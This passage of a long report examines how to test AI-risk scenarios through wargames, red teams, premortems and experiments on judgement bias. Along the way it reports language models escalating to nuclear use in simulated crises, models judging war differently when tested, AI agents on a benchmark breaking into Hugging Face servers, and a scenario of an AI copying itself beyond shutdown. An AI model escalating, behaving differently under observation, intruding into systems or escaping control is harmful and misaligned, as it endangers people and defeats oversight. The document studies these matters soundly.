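The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose an official gives H a 20% chance before the game. The theft would succeed in 90% of games if H is true and in 80% if H is false. After watching it succeed, the official should believe H with a probability of

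0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22%.

The game has changed almost nothing. If the theft would succeed in only 30% of games when H is false, the answer is

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.42 ≈ 43%.

The official saw the same thing in both cases, but the cases differ in what the game would have produced if H were false. An adjudicator who already assumes that states can steal whatever they want will let the theft succeed whether or not H is true, which brings the two figures closer together. If both are 90%, then however gripping the game was, the official's belief in H stays at 20%.

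A panel needs some knowledge to keep the figures apart. Nobody in the room attacks a real server, so Alder's actual security can affect the game only through what the designers, players and adjudicators know about it. A panel that includes someone who has tested such defences might keep the figures apart, but one whose members have all read the same few news articles probably won't.

An observer learns more from rulings that go against the adjudicator's assumptions. In the 90% and 80% case, a failed theft would lower the official's belief from 20% to 11%, while a successful one would raise it by only two points.

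The same reasoning applies to repeated games. With the figures at 90% and 30%, a second success in an independent game would raise belief from 43% to 69%. But if the same adjudicator runs both games with the same assumptions, a second success is nearly certain after the first, so belief should stay close to 43%.

Organisers can't look up these percentages, but they can test them. They could write two briefings, one describing Alder's security as poor and the other as excellent, and give them to different groups. If the theft succeeds equally often with both, the adjudicators are not responding to security.

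### Language models as players

Good human players are busy and expensive to bring together. CSIS argues that language models could take on their roles, which would make games cheaper and easier for others to replicate. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson, two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, say that models allow hundreds of runs in hours instead of dozens over months. But they also explain that every copy of a model has the same biases, so running it a thousand times gives a precise but wrong result, like weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. For the official in the Bayes example, a thousand games run by one model may provide little more evidence than a single game.

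Comparisons with people give some idea of how language models might bias a game. In one experiment, 107 national security experts played through a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and language models simulated the teams' responses. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), a later test of models on nuclear policy, reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their responses shifted when the scenario changed.

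In *Artificial Instinct*, Jaffer and Jones (2024) had a human committee and one run by OpenAI's GPT-4 manage the same crisis over a stranded US destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. With only one committee of each kind, it is hard to tell whether a difference comes from the model or from ordinary variation between committees. In *Playing the Adversary*, Wolfe (2026) had an AI system play the adversary in a wargame about a NATO crisis in the Arctic to test whether it could behave realistically and coherently as the crisis unfolded.

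Games between models have attracted more attention. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in a simulation of military and diplomatic decisions. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in some cases they used nuclear weapons. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that the most escalatory model was the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers.

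In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which three frontier models played 21 nuclear crisis games against one another. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and made strategic nuclear threats in 76%. Payne suspected that human-feedback training contributes to escalation, which is roughly the opposite of what Rivera's comparison suggests. Neither study settles the matter, since the single model without that training in Rivera's comparison could have been more aggressive for some other reason.

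Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, replied that such games yield data about language models and very little about people. The escalation did not surprise them. The classic texts on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on this material has had little exposure to the doubt that officials express in private.

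League and Dawson tested a different explanation. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a disputed border, with AI players that set their own aims. The states avoided war, though they carried out nuclear demonstrations. The researchers then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the states backed down again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were launched.

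League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models' disposition. They ran each version only a few times and say this can't decide the question. Their players also wrote moves freely, while Payne's chose from a menu, so either the goals or the move format could explain the different results. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the move format separately. Human players given the same orders would be a useful comparison. If people told to win the dispute mostly stop short of nuclear weapons, the models' disposition still matters, even if it only shows under an aggressive goal.

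Whoever writes the prompt now holds some of the discretion that used to belong to the umpire, and even incidental wording can matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a single decision in a fictional conflict. Their side had armed its nuclear weapons, the other side had none, and a launch would win the game with no possibility of retaliation. Only the language of the prompt changed, yet some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites work by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed the models' decisions. According to *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026), being tested can also change a model's judgements about war.

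Models may also repeat history instead of responding to events in the game. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that does this would be a poor guide to the theft of AI weights, which has little history to draw on.

Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that a model would capture "how weird people are", even if it mirrored human decisions in a game. League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal more about the models than about how people would fight. They still think the games are worth playing, because officials will increasingly use AI advice to make decisions, and someone should find out what that advice is like under pressure.

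### Language models as adjudicators

Adjudication is slow, which makes it tempting to delegate to language models. At the US Army War College, rigid games with burdensome adjudication had produced mixed results. War Room (2026), the college's online journal, reports that a few seminars in the 2026 academic year tried a simpler tabletop exercise in which language models sped up the rulings. Panda and Reddie propose that a model help the control team judge whether an unusual move is plausible, while people remain the players.

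Epstein measured how much such rulings vary in an exercise about a July 2026 incident. AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over nine games, scripted players made 378 moves, each with a stated chance of success. Epstein kept every die roll fixed and changed only the adjudicator. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook required a 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the move succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely, required a 12 and added nothing, so the move failed.

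Some of this variation is plain inconsistency. Epstein had Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5 rule on the same moves again and counted how many outcomes changed:

| Comparison | Model adjusts the rulebook's number | Model rules freely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 against its own earlier rulings | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro against its own earlier rulings | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 17.5% |

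When the models ruled freely, repeating a run changed nearly as many outcomes as switching to another company's model. Anchoring their rulings to a rulebook made them much more consistent, but the models differed widely in how often they departed from its numbers. Under the same instructions, Gemini kept the rulebook's number in 93% of its rulings and Opus in 16%.

A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 rulings, but the overall success rates barely differed because the panel turned 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The rulebook let 271 moves succeed, and the panel let 279 succeed. Disagreement among the panel's members did not predict departures from the rulebook, which were about as common when the members were close together as when they were far apart. No member reported being unsure in any of the 1,511 individual rulings.

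The reversals affected some of the exercise's conclusions. A new generation of AI agents resumed its predecessors' work in six of the nine games with the rulebook and in all nine with the panel. This result depended on 15 rulings and changed each time Epstein reran a model. Another finding, that the players would adopt a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every adjudicator, except in one rerun, where it held in eight. Epstein therefore advises organisers to report how many rulings each conclusion depends on, which they can count from their logs.

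Nine games is a small sample, and Epstein belongs to the project that built the exercise. A rulebook with a wrong number in it can still give consistent rulings, and the experiment has no correct answers to compare rulings with, so the more consistent method is not necessarily the more accurate one.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, a paper written with Mark Riedl, takes a harder line on models in open-ended games. When a model plays and adjudicates, its words determine both what an actor attempts and what then counts as having happened. The paper names five failure modes. In the Alder game, they might look like this:

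- Decision laundering: a minister who already wants to restrict AI exports presents the game's result as independent advice.
- Adjudication opacity: nobody can reconstruct why the theft succeeded.
- Role collapse: the model playing the hostile state drifts back into being a polite assistant.
- Escalation through adjudication: the adjudicating model describes a failed theft as an act of war, and the conflict grows without any player having chosen it.
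- Failure of strategic imagination: no model thinks of bribing the engineer.

Matlin argues that no game using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. This is a documented argument that the system is safe enough for that use, backed by evidence that outsiders can check. Ordinary benchmarks can't provide this evidence. Until someone provides it, the proper use of open-ended games is to stress-test AI systems that might influence decisions.

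Human games have never met such a standard. Rubel wrote in 2006 that the field had no accepted criteria for telling a sound game from a flawed one, and League and Dawson think AI should be compared with human play, not perfection. One reason to ask more of models is that a single popular model could umpire thousands of games with the same hidden bias, while human umpires tend to err in different directions. The standard makes most sense when someone wants to use a game's outcome as evidence. It seems excessive for a game that only reveals a missing government contact at Alder, because the company can confirm the gap without trusting the model.

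## Red teams and independent review

Written rules and recorded rulings expose an assumption only if somebody reads them looking for mistakes. Organisations often give that job to a red team, but the term covers several kinds of work, and a study that passes one kind may still fail another.

### Opponents, critics and reviewers

Suppose researchers have written the story of Alder and Birch, with a few games to support it, and want to know how far to trust it. They could ask somebody to play Birch and try to win. That player may find a move the researchers never considered, such as persuading ministers to make Alder share its research. But the player has to accept the game's assumptions, so if automated research could never triple Alder's progress, playing Birch well won't reveal the mistake.

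A critic of assumptions challenges the written argument instead, for example by asking whether Alder has enough computing power to triple its progress. But checking claims one by one may not reveal what a determined rival would do.

An outside reviewer examines how the researchers did the study. They may have played six games and reported only the four in which Birch cut its tests. A reviewer with the full records would find the omission, which a critic who sees only the finished argument would miss. But a reviewer who looks only at procedure can approve a carefully run study of an impossible situation.

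AI companies use "red teaming" in a different sense, to mean technical tests in which people try to make a model misbehave.

### Working through the assumptions

Scenario writers begin by listing their assumptions, including unstated ones such as the government's absence. They will need help with this, as *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) warns that people who develop a concept rarely address their own assumptions about it.

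Next, the authors rank the assumptions by how much the conclusion depends on them. Downes-Martin's group recommends a sensitivity analysis of the questionable ones, which means changing an assumption and seeing how far the result moves. The story's five steps had an 80% chance each, for a total of 33%. Suppose several readers now make their own estimates, and the authors put the lowest and highest into the calculation, one assumption at a time:

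| Assumption | Readers' estimates | Probability of the whole story |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birch cuts its tests | 20% to 90% | 8% to 37% |
| The government stays out (not one of the five steps) | 30% to 95% | 10% to 31% |
| The shorter tests miss the flaw | 70% to 90% | 29% to 37% |

Birch's decision moves the total by 29 percentage points, while the missed flaw moves it by only 8, so the critics should start with Birch's decision. This ranking won't reveal a mistake that all the readers share, because they wouldn't disagree about it. The authors should therefore also try some extreme values of their own.

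Asking a scenario's authors which assumptions matter most would be quicker than collecting separate estimates, but language models, at least, are bad at predicting where their own forecasts will disagree. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the factual questions that would divide their forecasts. They then compared many separate forecasts for each of 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The predicted disagreements overlapped with the real ones less than they would have if the two lists had been shuffled together at random. For the possible bankruptcy of Frontier Airlines, a model predicted that the company's cash would be decisive, but one actual disagreement was over how much a rival airline's recent bankruptcy mattered. People may know their own reasoning better than models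 do, but collecting separate estimates is a precaution that takes little effort.

The authors then give each important assumption to a named critic and answer the objections in writing. The critic assigned to Birch's decision might argue that the company could hire away Alder's staff instead of cutting its own tests. If the authors accept this and lower the probability of that step from 80% to 50%, the probability of the whole story falls from 33% to 20%. They record both figures and the objection that caused the change. If they reject the objection, they record why. These records let later readers see whether the criticism had any effect.

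Miller and Rosenblum (2017) have run exercises in which officials imagine that a strategy has failed. They worried that the results might leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for the strategy, so they worked quietly in a trusted group and wrote nothing down. This probably makes officials franker, but no outsider can check whether anybody dealt with their doubts. It might be enough to keep the discussion and the critics' names private, and to record only each objection and its answer.

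### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

Researchers have mostly tested a simple kind of critic, the devil's advocate, who argues against a proposal on request. Charles Schwenk pooled these experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to a summary by De Dreu and Weingart (2003), it found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

Schwenk also studied dialectical inquiry, in which a second plan built on opposite assumptions competes with the original. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that both techniques did better than expert advice given without any conflict. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared the two techniques in 25 groups with a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced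 better assumptions but took longer to write their plans. For a team testing an AI scenario, better assumptions are probably worth the extra time.

A devil's advocate may still be a poor substitute for someone who really disagrees. Charlan Nemeth's research group tested this in an experiment that Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes. Participants considered a compensation case and read arguments that seemed to come from other people but that the researchers had written in advance. Each participant learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. In some versions, another person argued for a high one. Participants either believed that this person meant it or knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, but the arguments were identical. When participants then listed their thoughts, the devil's advocate seemed mainly to have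 made them think of more support for the view they already held.

That experiment measured thoughts, so Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, looked at the quantity and quality of people's solutions. They compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to hold the assigned view, and one known to reject it. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. Even the devil's advocate who was known to believe the argument did worse, which suggests that the assignment itself weakens the criticism. *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, an interview in Behavioral Scientist, offers the explanation that nobody can properly argue with a person who is pretending.

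These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because he compared devil's advocates with no critic, while Nemeth compared them with real dissenters. An assigned critic is probably better than nobody and worse than a colleague who disagrees. De Dreu and Weingart cite a 2002 experiment that supports this, in which teams made better decisions if their members had disagreed before the discussion. They add that the benefit disappears quickly once the conflict becomes intense.

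### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a premortem, the team criticizes its own plan. In the psychologist Gary Klein's 2007 version, the leader tells the team to assume that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone writes down possible reasons alone, and then they take turns reading them out. This instruction lets members raise doubts without seeming disloyal.

Klein based the premortem on a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality. As Collins points out in *The premortem*, Klein nevertheless wrote that the technique improves the "ability to correctly identify reasons" by 30%.

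*Creativity in Strategic Planning* (Rollier and Turner, 1992) measured the quality of plans as well as the number of statements in them. Its 64 participants, who had an average of 20 years' business experience, each wrote plans for two companies. For one company, they read scenarios of the future. For the other, they read scenarios written in the past tense and explained how the company had succeeded. Participants produced an average of 15.0 planning statements when looking back and 13.5 when looking ahead, a difference of 11%. Two retired planning executives then rated the plans on 18 questions and found no significant difference on any of them. The executives agreed only weakly with each other (a correlation of 0.35), so they could have missed a modest improvement. Looking back also gave participants no more ideas about what to monitor as the plan went ahead, so the study doesn't support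 using the technique to find indicators.

Several newer experiments measured how premortems affect confidence in a plan. In 2010 Beth Veinott and colleagues had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports that a premortem lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. In *Premortem* (2020), Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott found a similar effect in 53 students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. Confidence fell more after a premortem than after imagining success or doing an unrelated task, a large effect of 0.81 standard deviations. In another experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly.

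A premortem that lowers people's confidence in a plan is an improvement only if they were overconfident. Researchers could test this by giving people a mix of sound and flawed plans and checking whether a premortem lowers confidence more in the flawed ones. If it lowers confidence equally in both, it doesn't help people choose between them.

The best evidence that premortems find better ideas is in Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*. According to Collins, 101 experienced managers and engineers worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. The teams had 45 minutes to list risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Judges who did not know which method a team had used scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both. They also found more of the surprises that had occurred in the real project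 behind the exercise, though this is only one case.

Outside the laboratory, EFCOG, an association of US energy contractors, reviewed 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site and credits them with greatly improving teams' ability to identify risks. This is encouraging, but the review was not a controlled comparison. There is also some evidence that premortems improve performance. Teams of Army cadets committed fewer fouls in timed field exercises after a premortem than after a standard military plan review, and took no longer.

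The one direct test of whether red-team methods improve forecast accuracy used language models. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models 100 questions about events in late 2024 and varied the instructions. The models' average Brier scores were between 0.21 and 0.23 (on a scale from 0 to 1). Asking for a premortem improved the score by 0.008, self-critique by 0.004 and a simulated debate by 0.003. These gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Much stronger models have since appeared and might respond differently. A model that criticises its own answer is also hardly independent, so the result is weak evidence about human red teams.

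### Sponsors and review boards

A wargame's sponsor often wants a particular answer. Downes-Martin's group asked a team of experienced wargamers how to design a game that would deceive a decision maker. Their suggestions included letting the sponsor lead Blue (the sponsor's own side), putting advocates of the idea being tested on the adjudication team, and restricting the assumptions until only one result was possible.

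The group advises that sponsors and others with a stake in the result should play Red, the opponent, and should never play Blue or adjudicate. If Alder pays for a game about the theft of its model, its executives should play the spies. They then have to look for weaknesses in their own security, and will find it harder to dismiss the ones they exploit. As adjudicators, they could simply rule that the theft failed. Executives might play the spies half-heartedly, but the group's proposal to have independent monitors watch the teams would help with that.

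It also recommends that an independent review board examine the assumptions, data, adjudication and analysis, and have the power to reject assumptions. Checking the analysis matters because organisers sometimes report a conclusion as the players' finding when it did not come from play. Few stakeholders would notice, since they rarely read the full report and prefer the quick briefing straight after the game.

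This advice rests on professional judgement rather than experiments, and the group did not fully agree on what makes a game valid. One member, Gil Cardona, wrote that a game is valid if it meets its objectives and the sponsor leaves satisfied, a test that a flattering game could easily pass. The group as a whole recommends keeping a game as consistent as possible with the sponsor's preconceptions so that the sponsor accepts the results. It also recommends not letting those preconceptions drive the analysis, and organisers may find it hard to do both.

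### Why criticism can fail

Critics without authority can be right and still change nothing, as the opposing commander in Millennium Challenge 2002 complained. A board that can reject assumptions is harder to ignore, and written answers at least show when authors have ignored a critic. However, critics can also misuse their power. Miller and Rosenblum warn that participants may weaken or delay a plan while trying in vain to remove every risk. A deadline and a fixed list of assumptions to review would limit this.

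Critics may also share the scenario team's outlook. Suppose each of five critics has a 40% chance of spotting a flaw. If they think independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. If they all reason alike, the chance is still 40%. *AI 2027* and the Centre for Future Generations both collected expert feedback, but the number of experts matters less than how differently they think. Downes-Martin and colleagues suggest bringing in fraud investigators, psychologists and people who run business games. A scenario team could also look for experts who have already published the opposite conclusion.

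Critics who object only for show are the hardest problem to detect, because their objections may look just as good on paper as sincere ones. Nemeth's experiments suggest recruiting people who really disagree. One way to find them is to have candidates write down their own probabilities before they see the authors' figures. If the authors gave Birch an 80% chance of cutting its tests, a candidate who said 20% should get the job over one who said 75%, who would have little to argue about with them.

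## Experiments on how scenarios change judgement and decisions

Just reading the story of Alder and Birch may make a critic think its ending is more likely. Psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story to be more likely than its ending alone, and that imagining an event can make them expect it. Tests with students, managers and transport experts confirm that scenarios change people's judgements, but few could show whether the new judgements were better.

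### Detail that makes a story more convincing

Every detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true exactly as told, because a combination of events can't be more likely than any one of them. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people's judgements follow this rule. In their best-known problem, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and 85% judged it more probable that she was a bank teller and active feminist than that she was a bank teller. In a version that described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone correctly judged "bank teller" more probable.

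Medical expertise did not prevent the mistake. The researchers asked 103 hospital doctors to rank how likely a patient was to have various symptoms. One question involved a blood clot in the lung, after which partial paralysis is very unusual and shortness of breath is typical. On average across such questions, 91% of the doctors ranked the two symptoms together as more likely than the unusual one alone. Training in statistics helped more. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake about Linda when they rated both statements on a scale.

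The researchers tested whether people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answers reasonable. They changed the statement to "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", but 57% of a new group still rated the combination higher. Other psychologists have argued that the word "probable" is ambiguous, which may explain some of the answers about Linda, but students made the same mistake in a betting game that never used the word. They chose a sequence of colours and could win $25 if it came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The longer sequence contains the shorter one, so it can never win when the shorter one loses.

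Scenario writers should probably worry most about causal detail. In one experiment, 58% of students thought a man from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the researchers removed the causal link by asking about the age of a second, unrelated man instead.

Forecasts showed the same pattern. In April 1982, half of a group of 245 students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. The other half estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The geometric mean of the estimates was 2.2% for any flood and 3.1% for a flood caused by the earthquake, although any flood includes one caused by an earthquake.

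That July, Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many of these analysts had used scenarios in their work. On average, one group gave a 0.14% chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47% to the same event combined with a Russian invasion of Poland. Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. Readers of a published scenario are in the same position, because they rarely see the ending on its own alongside the full story.

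Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. A reader of the Alder and Birch story might therefore judge how likely an escape is after two-week tests and forget to ask how likely such short tests are. Copying the Istanbul design would test for this. One group of readers would estimate the chance that by September an AI system has copied itself around the world and nobody can switch it off. A second group would read the full story and estimate the chance that all of it happens. If the second group's estimate is higher, the details have misled them.

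Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could be highly misleading as the main tool for judging probabilities.

### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an event can make people think it more likely, even without a causal explanation. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a recent champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' predictions of the team's record did not differ.

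Some students also had to explain the event they had imagined, but this made no further difference. Carroll concluded that people judge an event as more likely when it comes to mind easily. Some of the drop in confidence after a premortem may therefore come from picturing the failure rather than from any weakness the team discovered.

### When the possibilities add up to 158%

Scenario consultants say that imagining several futures protects people from this kind of bias, since no single story can dominate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this idea on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment*. He had them work through scenarios about the possible break-up of Canada and the future of the Japanese economy, according to the economist Bryan Caplan's summary for Econlib (2006).

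Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. After the experts had imagined scenarios such as Quebec seceding or Alberta moving closer to the United States, the average total for Canada was 158%. Each path seemed more likely once they had pictured it, and they did not lower the other probabilities to compensate.

The experts also raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen. This is weaker evidence than the 158% total, because an unlikely event may deserve a higher probability even if it never occurs. The total is wrong regardless of what happened in Canada, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%.

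Rescaling probabilities to total 100% can still leave some of them too high. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that an AI system escapes this year and an 80% chance that none does. The reader then studies four stories, each with a different escape route, and gives each route 15% while leaving "no escape" at 80%. The total is now 140%. Dividing everything by 1.4 brings it back to 100%, but the chance of an escape is now 43%, more than double the original estimate. Some of that rise may be justified if the reader had overlooked a real route, but the reader can't tell how much from the arithmetic. The reader should at least compare the new figure with the old one and name the facts that justify the change.

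Tetlock's earlier studies had divided experts into "foxes", who are open-minded, and "hedgehogs", who rely on one big theory. Foxes usually forecast better. In the scenario exercises, however, foxes who specialised in the topic inflated their probabilities most, while hedgehogs dismissed the odd possibilities and did better, as Econlib reports. If this also holds for AI, the open-minded specialists whom most scenario teams would want to recruit may most need safeguards against inflating the probabilities of their own scenarios. The scenario training in a later forecasting tournament included a warning about probabilities that add up to more than 100%.

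### Does scenario planning make people less sure?

Scenario planning is supposed to reduce overconfidence. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on how it affects managers' judgement, all with students. Two measured confidence and reached opposite conclusions.

In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had business students forecast figures related to strategic issues of their own choice, such as a profit margin or market share, with a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, the students widened their ranges, which suggests they had become less sure. In 1996 Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology students for forecasts five decades ahead, on topics such as world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who used one or more scenarios were more confident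 in their forecasts than a control group.

Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges because they had spent longer on the problem. His students also knew more about their topics than Kuhn and Sniezek's did. The measures may matter too, since people can widen a range and still feel sure about the number in the middle of it. Kuhn and Sniezek's comparison is stronger, but managers who plan for their own business are probably more like Schoemaker's students.

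As with premortems, lowering people's confidence is an improvement only if they were overconfident. If managers' 90% ranges already contain the true figure nine times in ten, widening them only makes the forecasts vaguer.

In the third experiment, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. That is a real improvement, because wording shouldn't affect the choice. The students also rated their decisions as better, but people who have just put effort into a method may rate its results generously.

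### Freight experts and 30-year investments

Phadnis and colleagues wanted to test scenarios on experts with real decisions to make. They ran workshops at three American agencies that were choosing investments in highways, railways, ports and other freight infrastructure for the next 30 years. The agencies picked participants who knew the region, including heads of haulage firms, transport executives from large companies and government planners.

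A few days before each workshop, the experts answered a questionnaire about whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, while keeping the mix of organisations similar across the groups. The experts read a brochure about their scenario beforehand, and at the workshop they watched a video set in it and discussed what freight transport would need in that world. Each expert divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful each would be in the scenario, vetoed one to three as wasteful, and then answered the questionnaire again. After lunch, the groups presented their results to one another, everyone discussed which investments would be useful in most of the scenarios, and the experts answered the questionnaire a third time.

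Experts at a state transport department made 343 judgements before the workshop and had changed 189 of them (55%) by the end. Experts at an ocean port changed 198 of 285 (69.5%). Average confidence hardly changed, because some experts became more confident and others less. It went from 81.1% to 81.4% at the port, and the transport department's experts were "highly certain" of 46% of their judgements both before and after.

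The percentages of changed judgements include even very small changes, so an expert who still supported a railway line but moved one step down the confidence scale counted as having changed. The port's questionnaire had seven levels of confidence and the transport department's had four, which may be one reason the port's figure was higher. There was also no control group, because the agencies needed every expert's advice. Some people give different answers when they fill in the same questionnaire twice, and a day of talking to colleagues could change minds without any scenarios.

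The answers before lunch show more clearly the effect that a single scenario can have. Experts had to say what the agency should really do over the next 30 years, not what would suit their assigned scenario. Yet when experts at the port changed their minds about an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favour if their group had found it useful in its scenario, compared with only 31% if the group had found it wasteful. Scenarios were assigned at random, so an expert's advice on a real port depended partly on chance. The comparison is a little circular, because the same experts' votes determined which investments counted as useful. Still, it suggests that an organisation should not show its experts one scenario and then ask for their advice.

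Experts were least likely to change the judgements they had started out most confident in. In both workshops they changed about 36% of these, compared with 56% of all judgements at the transport department and 71% at the port. Part of the gap exists because someone who is already certain that a project is good can't become more favourable to it.

At the third workshop, in a federal transport agency, the researchers tested whether scenarios make people prefer flexible plans. Before and after the workshop, 27 experts chose among four strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings. The least flexible strategy was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set money aside for that type of infrastructure and choose the projects later. The share of the 351 answers favouring the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50%, while the share favouring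 the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%.

This is the study's most useful result for planners, but it is less certain than it looks. The questionnaire drew attention to how flexible each strategy was, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers expected. Their significance test also treated the 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them. Half the answers still favoured the least flexible strategy. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that American infrastructure may have been in such poor condition that the experts wanted to start building regardless of how the future turned out.

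### Abandoning a failing strategy

Nobody will know for decades whether the freight experts' new advice was better. In a game, researchers can judge players' choices within an afternoon, because the designers decide which strategy wins. Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, had people play a business simulation over several rounds in which the old strategy stopped working and players had to change to succeed. Players who imagined different futures for their industry in a scenario exercise were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if a player had done very well with the old strategy.

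This is better evidence that scenarios improve decisions than a change in confidence would be, because switching was the right choice. But any technique that makes people more inclined to switch would also improve their results in a game that rewards switching. The researchers could test for this by adding a second game in which the old strategy has a bad round and then recovers. If scenario users abandon that strategy too, the exercise has made them more willing to change without improving their judgement about when to do so.

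Real managers may also respond to scenarios by clinging to their old strategy. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* (Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2008) compares a successful scenario project with a failed one at a company it calls Beta Co. Before the failed project, researchers interviewed the nine members of Beta Co's senior management team. The managers knew their main product might not last, but they doubted they could sell anything else. One expected the company to be gone in ten years if nothing changed, while another saw "no real rush to adapt". Some said the decision belonged to the board.

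Wright and colleagues explain the failure with a theory by the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann. According to the theory, people who see serious risks both in changing course and in staying put, and have no hope of a better option, protect themselves from the stress by postponing the decision, leaving it to someone else or exaggerating the merits of what they are already doing. Scenarios that show the current strategy failing, but offer no acceptable alternative, increase the stress and so strengthen these habits. Evidence from two companies can't prove the theory, and the researchers applied it after they knew how both projects had ended. It still suggests a precaution for AI scenarios. A minister who reads that nobody can switch off Birch's system, and sees nothing to do about it, may put the report aside, so the scenario could include at least one decision that the minister could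 still take in March.

### Decision styles and company results

Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, asked 170 participants from ten organisations how they usually make decisions, before and after a scenario project. Participants rated themselves from 1 to 5 on five decision-making styles. The average score for a rational style fell from 3.78 to 2.71, while the score for an intuitive style rose from 2.91 to 4.02. Participants also became more inclined to consult others, and less inclined to avoid decisions or make them on the spur of the moment. A comparison group of 44 people who did no scenario planning hardly changed, except that their scores for avoiding decisions rose.

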